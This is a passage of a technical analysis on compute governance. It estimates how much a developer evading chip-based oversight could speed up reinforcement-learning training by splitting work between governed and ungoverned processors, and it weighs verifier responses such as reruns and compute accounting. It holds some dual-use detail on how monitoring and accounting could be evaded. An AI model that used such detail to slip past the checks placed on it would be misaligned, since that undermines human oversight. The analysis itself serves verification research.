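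| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Up to 0.2, for one part of the model | At least 1.36 | At least 1.45 |
| Motif 3 | 0.75–0.95 | 1.02–1.09 | 1.34–1.36 |
| Xing4 | Up to 0.72 | At least 1.10 | At least 1.37 |

The last column is probably the better guide. These developers recomputed activations because their accelerators did not have enough memory, and an evader's ungoverned processors probably would not either. In that case, the limit stays between 1.33 and 1.5 for any value of r.

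### The reinforcement-learning loop

Pre-training uses text that already exists. In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its own training data. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describe a repeated cycle with four steps that take time:

1. The model receives a batch of tasks and makes several attempts at each. These attempts are the rollouts.
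2. A program checks the answers, or another model scores them.
3. The training software works out which attempts to encourage, runs a forward and backward pass over them, and updates the weights.
4. The machines that generate rollouts receive the new weights.

GRPO, which many of these systems use, compares each attempt's score with the average for the same task. If all the attempts at a task get the same score, the model learns nothing from them, although they took as much computation to generate as other attempts.

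Only the third step, the update, needs a backward pass, and many developers already run it on separate machines. The model generates rollouts token by token and they vary in length, while an update processes whole sequences in regular batches. When generation and updates have to wait for each other, chips that finish early stand idle. *ReFlow* (Tian, Su and colleagues, 2026) found that this idle time could reach 60% of an iteration.

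Reinforcement-learning runs routinely separate rollout generation from model updates, a division that would be very unusual in pre-training. *Relax* (2026) describes a system in which separate GPU clusters do the two jobs and exchange data only through a queue. GLM-5's developers also separated them. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a run that trained the later GLM-5.2 on coding tasks, using 32 Nvidia GB300 GPUs for rollouts and 32 for updates. DeepSeek generates its rollouts with a service that other jobs on the same cluster can interrupt.

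The two sides also exchange far less data per token than they would if only the backward pass moved. Rollouts are sent as text, usually with the probability the model gave each token. At 4 bytes for each token and 4 for its probability, a 10,000-token rollout takes up 80 kilobytes. The activations for 10,000 tokens of GPT-3 would take up about 400 gigabytes, even without attention's intermediate results. The machines that perform the update run their own forward pass on the text, so they do not need to receive activations.

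At each position, GLM-5's attention selects 2,048 earlier tokens, and the inference and training systems have to select the same ones. Recording every selection would have required too much storage and communication, so the developers used a selection method that gives the same result each time.

The new weights still have to reach the machines that generate rollouts. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, and its rollout GPUs store the weights as 8-bit numbers, so a full update would be about 744 gigabytes. A verifier could look for this traffic even though the rollouts are tiny.

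### Counting the FLOP

A model with N parameters uses about 2N FLOP for each token it generates and 6N for each token it trains on. The total for a run is

2N × T₉ + 6N × Tₜ

where T₉ is the number of generated tokens and Tₜ the number of trained tokens. Let k be T₉/Tₜ, the number of tokens generated per token trained on. If the whole update runs on ungoverned processors, their share of the FLOP is

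q = 6 / (2k + 6) = 3 / (k + 3)

and by the 1/q rule the gain cannot exceed 1 + k/3.

| Tokens generated per token trained on (k) | Update's share of FLOP (q) | Highest gain | Factor for correcting a reading from governed chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 1.17 | 7 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.33 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 1.67 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 2.33 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 3.67 | 1.38 |
| 23 | 0.12 | 8.7 | 1.13 |

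If the model trains once on every token it generates, the limit is 1.33. This is lower than in pre-training because the ungoverned processors also run the update's forward pass. With this arrangement, the limit exceeds 1.5 only when k is above 1.5. Keeping the update's forward pass on the governed chips would raise the limit from 1.33 to 2, but those chips would again have to send activations.

The last column matters to verifiers who rely on meters. Multiplying a reading by three is enough to cover the total FLOP of a pre-training run, but not of a reinforcement learning run with k below 1.5, because governed chips then perform less than a third of the FLOP. When k is high, the meters record almost the whole run.

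Published values vary widely. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, on simulated customer-service tasks. In each of 50 rounds, the model made 16 attempts at each of 20 tasks. In total, it generated 2.49 billion tokens and trained on 108 million, or about 23 generated tokens for each one trained on (k = 23). Generation took 89% of the FLOP and training took 11% (q = 0.11), so the limit is about 9 instead of 1.5.

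That figure is probably too high. Gill and colleagues' count of generated tokens comes to about 156,000 for each of the run's 16,000 rollouts, but the rollouts used for training averaged only 7,000 to 17,000 tokens. The count includes text that the model reads, and the gap suggests that the count adds the earlier conversation again at every turn. Serving software normally stores the results of processing earlier text, so it avoids repeating most of that work.

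A corrected figure can be estimated from the number of tasks. Gill and colleagues dropped tasks on which every attempt got the same score, which left 8 to 20 of the 20 tasks in each round. If each token is counted once and the dropped rollouts were about as long as the others, k was between 1 and 2.5, and the limit would be 1.3 to 1.8. The run used LoRA, which needs only about 4N FLOP per trained token, and adjusting for this raises the range to 1.5 to 2.3. The same adjustment would raise the limit calculated from the published token counts to 12.5.

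The experiment was meant to save computation by ending a rollout early once a small model could predict whether it would succeed. This cut total FLOP by up to 47% while keeping the final success rate within one standard deviation of ordinary training. In that version, k fell from 23 to 19 by the published counts, and the limit fell to 7.2. Developers have good reason to waste less computation on rollouts, which tends to reduce an evader's possible gain.

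Updates can also take most of the FLOP. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) tested different ways to divide a fixed budget between rollouts, updates and scoring. It trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems with LoRA and two attempts per problem. When simple rules scored the answers, the 3-billion-parameter model reached its highest training reward with about 72% of the FLOP in updates, which gives a limit of 1.39. When a separate 7-billion-parameter model scored the reasoning, the best share for updates was 44–45%, which raises the limit to about 2.2. The scoring model runs only forward passes, so its work could stay on the governed chips. These are the best results from a small set of trials with one model family, and the best division of the budget was different under other measures of success.

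Some algorithms, such as PPO, use several models. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* describes a common PPO setup with four: one that learns the task, one that scores attempts, one that predicts future scores, and a fixed copy for comparison. The model that predicts scores is also trained, which doubles the compute for updates if all four models are the same size. In that case, with k = 1, each token takes 2N FLOP for generation, 6N for the other three models' forward passes, and 12N for the two updates. The updates' share is then 60%, and the limit is 1.67.

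For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek replaced a mixed reinforcement-learning stage with on-policy distillation, in which the model generates text and learns to match the probabilities that more than ten specialist models assign to that text. If one specialist of the same size processes each token, its forward pass adds 2N to the usual 8N, and the updates again take 60% of the total.

Developers can also train on the same rollout more than once. Tian and colleagues mix recent rollouts into later batches, which helped raise training throughput to as much as 2.06 times that of existing systems. Simply reusing a fixed fraction of old rollouts slowed learning in their tests, so their system has to choose the rollouts carefully. If half the tokens in each batch were reused and the rest were new, k would be 0.5 and the limit only 1.17.

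### Why rollouts take a larger share of the time

Rollouts account for a much larger share of training time than of training FLOP. Gholipour and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which rollouts took about 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time for each training step. In their own runs, rollouts took 49% of the time in a basic test and 58% when the model wrote longer chains of reasoning. Tian and colleagues cite around 80%.

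The difference arises mainly because a chip has to read the model's weights from memory to generate each token, but does little arithmetic with them unless it is working on many rollouts at once. An update processes all the tokens in a rollout together and makes better use of the chip. With a k of 1, rollouts account for 25% of the FLOP. To take up 70% of the time, they would have to run at a seventh of the update's FLOP/s. Waiting for the longest rollouts, or for outside tools to respond, also adds time without adding FLOP.

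An evader cares about time, so these measurements suggest higher limits. If ungoverned processors would spend 70% of their time on rollouts, moving the rollouts to governed chips could make training up to 3.3 times as fast. The limit is 10 times at 90% and about 2 times at 49%. But the survey's measurements come from systems in which the update waits for the rollouts to finish. A competent evader training only on ungoverned processors could overlap the two and lose less time, which would reduce the benefit of using governed chips.

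In the GLM-5.2 run, which used an overlapping system, half the GPUs generated rollouts, so the limit is 2 if both halves were equally busy. This is only a rough guide, because the 32 training GPUs had to hold a very large model, and memory determined how the developers split the model across them.

### Reinforcement learning's share of frontier training

These higher limits apply only to reinforcement learning, so their effect on a whole model depends on reinforcement learning's share of its training compute. No leading developer appears to have published that share for a 2026 model. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* reports that OpenAI used another order of magnitude more reinforcement-learning compute to develop its o3 model, but this increase is not a share of total training compute.

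Two figures from 2025 suggest that the compute used for training after pre-training varies widely relative to pre-training compute. DeepSeek reported that the post-training compute budget for DeepSeek-V3.2 was more than 10% of its pre-training compute. When xAI launched Grok 4, it showed a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pre-training.

The offloaded share for a whole model is the average of the shares for its stages, weighted by each stage's FLOP. The table uses 2/3 for pre-training and two values of k for reinforcement learning.

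| Reinforcement learning's share of total FLOP | Highest overall gain with k = 1 | Highest overall gain with k = 23 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.48 | 1.64 |
| 50% | 1.41 | 2.6 |

If reinforcement learning takes a tenth of the compute, the overall limit stays close to 1.5 even with the highest published k, but if it takes half, the limit depends heavily on k. A developer who starts from someone else's published model does no pre-training, so only the limit for reinforcement learning applies.

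### Checks that do not rely on recognising training

Rollouts are inference, so checks that depend on telling training from inference become weaker as reinforcement learning's share of training grows. Verifiers can respond by testing whether individual workloads match their declarations, or by accounting for nearly all the computation on declared servers.

The first reply relies on rerunning a random sample of the recorded inference with the permitted model, and the sample can be small. If an undeclared model handled 1% of the recorded requests, 459 random reruns would include at least one of those requests with 99% probability. If it handled 0.1%, about 4,600 reruns would be enough. The verifier must choose the sample after the operator has committed to the record, because otherwise the operator could prepare only the requests that will be checked.

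Small numerical differences make such reruns harder. Gholipour and colleagues note that rollout and training software can assign different probabilities to the same tokens, even with identical weights. A verifier would have to tolerate differences of this size, so a small change to the weights might go unnoticed.

DeepSeek has shown that a developer can remove much of this uncertainty. For DeepSeek-V4, its engineers wrote low-level programs that give bit-for-bit identical results for a token wherever it appears in a batch, and made the results match across pre-training, later training and inference. They report that this slowed the work only slightly. DeepSeek also logs every generated token and every command a model issues in its test environments, so it can replay past sessions. It built these tools for debugging and recovering interrupted jobs. With them, exact reruns are practical on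 a large production system, but nobody appears to have tested the tools against an operator who falsifies the records.

Reruns cover only the work that an operator declares. The second reply, compute accounting, compares the declared work with everything the chips did. It is most useful where the possible gain is largest, because a larger gain requires more governed compute. To multiply its speed by g, an evader has to use g − 1 units of governed compute for every ungoverned unit. In the earlier case of 100 governed and 5 ungoverned units, a gain of 8.7 would use 38% of the governed fleet instead of 2.5%, which is much harder to explain as an error in the records.

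This directly measures how accurate the accounting must be. In the table, the unexplained share is the part of the fleet's capacity that the verifier cannot match to declared work. The gain also cannot exceed the 1/q limit for the kind of training involved.

| Unexplained share of a governed fleet of 100 units | Highest gain with 5 ungoverned units | Highest gain with 1 ungoverned unit |
|---|---|---|
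| 1% | 1.2 | 2 |
| 6% | 2.2 | 7 |
| 41% | 9.2 | 42 |

The 6% row matches Dean and Larsen's expected error and the strictest limit on hidden work that Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculated for power monitoring. The 41% row matches the hidden work in their A100 test. At 41%, accounting would hardly restrict even a run with a k of 23. At 1%, it would keep an evader with 5 ungoverned units below the limit for pre-training.

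Accounting must also measure the operations that chips perform, because working time is a poor substitute. Chips generating text can be busy while running at a small fraction of their peak speed, and the idle times reported by Tian and colleagues show that chips in an honest reinforcement-learning system can spend much of an iteration waiting. If a verifier assumed that declared work used all of a server's capacity, the accounts would balance no matter what the server did.

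Developers have therefore demonstrated more of what is needed for workload checks than for full accounting. Exact reruns already work inside at least one company. Ansari estimates that secure meters for counting a chip's operations are still years from wide use, and nobody appears to have published a test that accounts for nearly all the computation in a working data centre.
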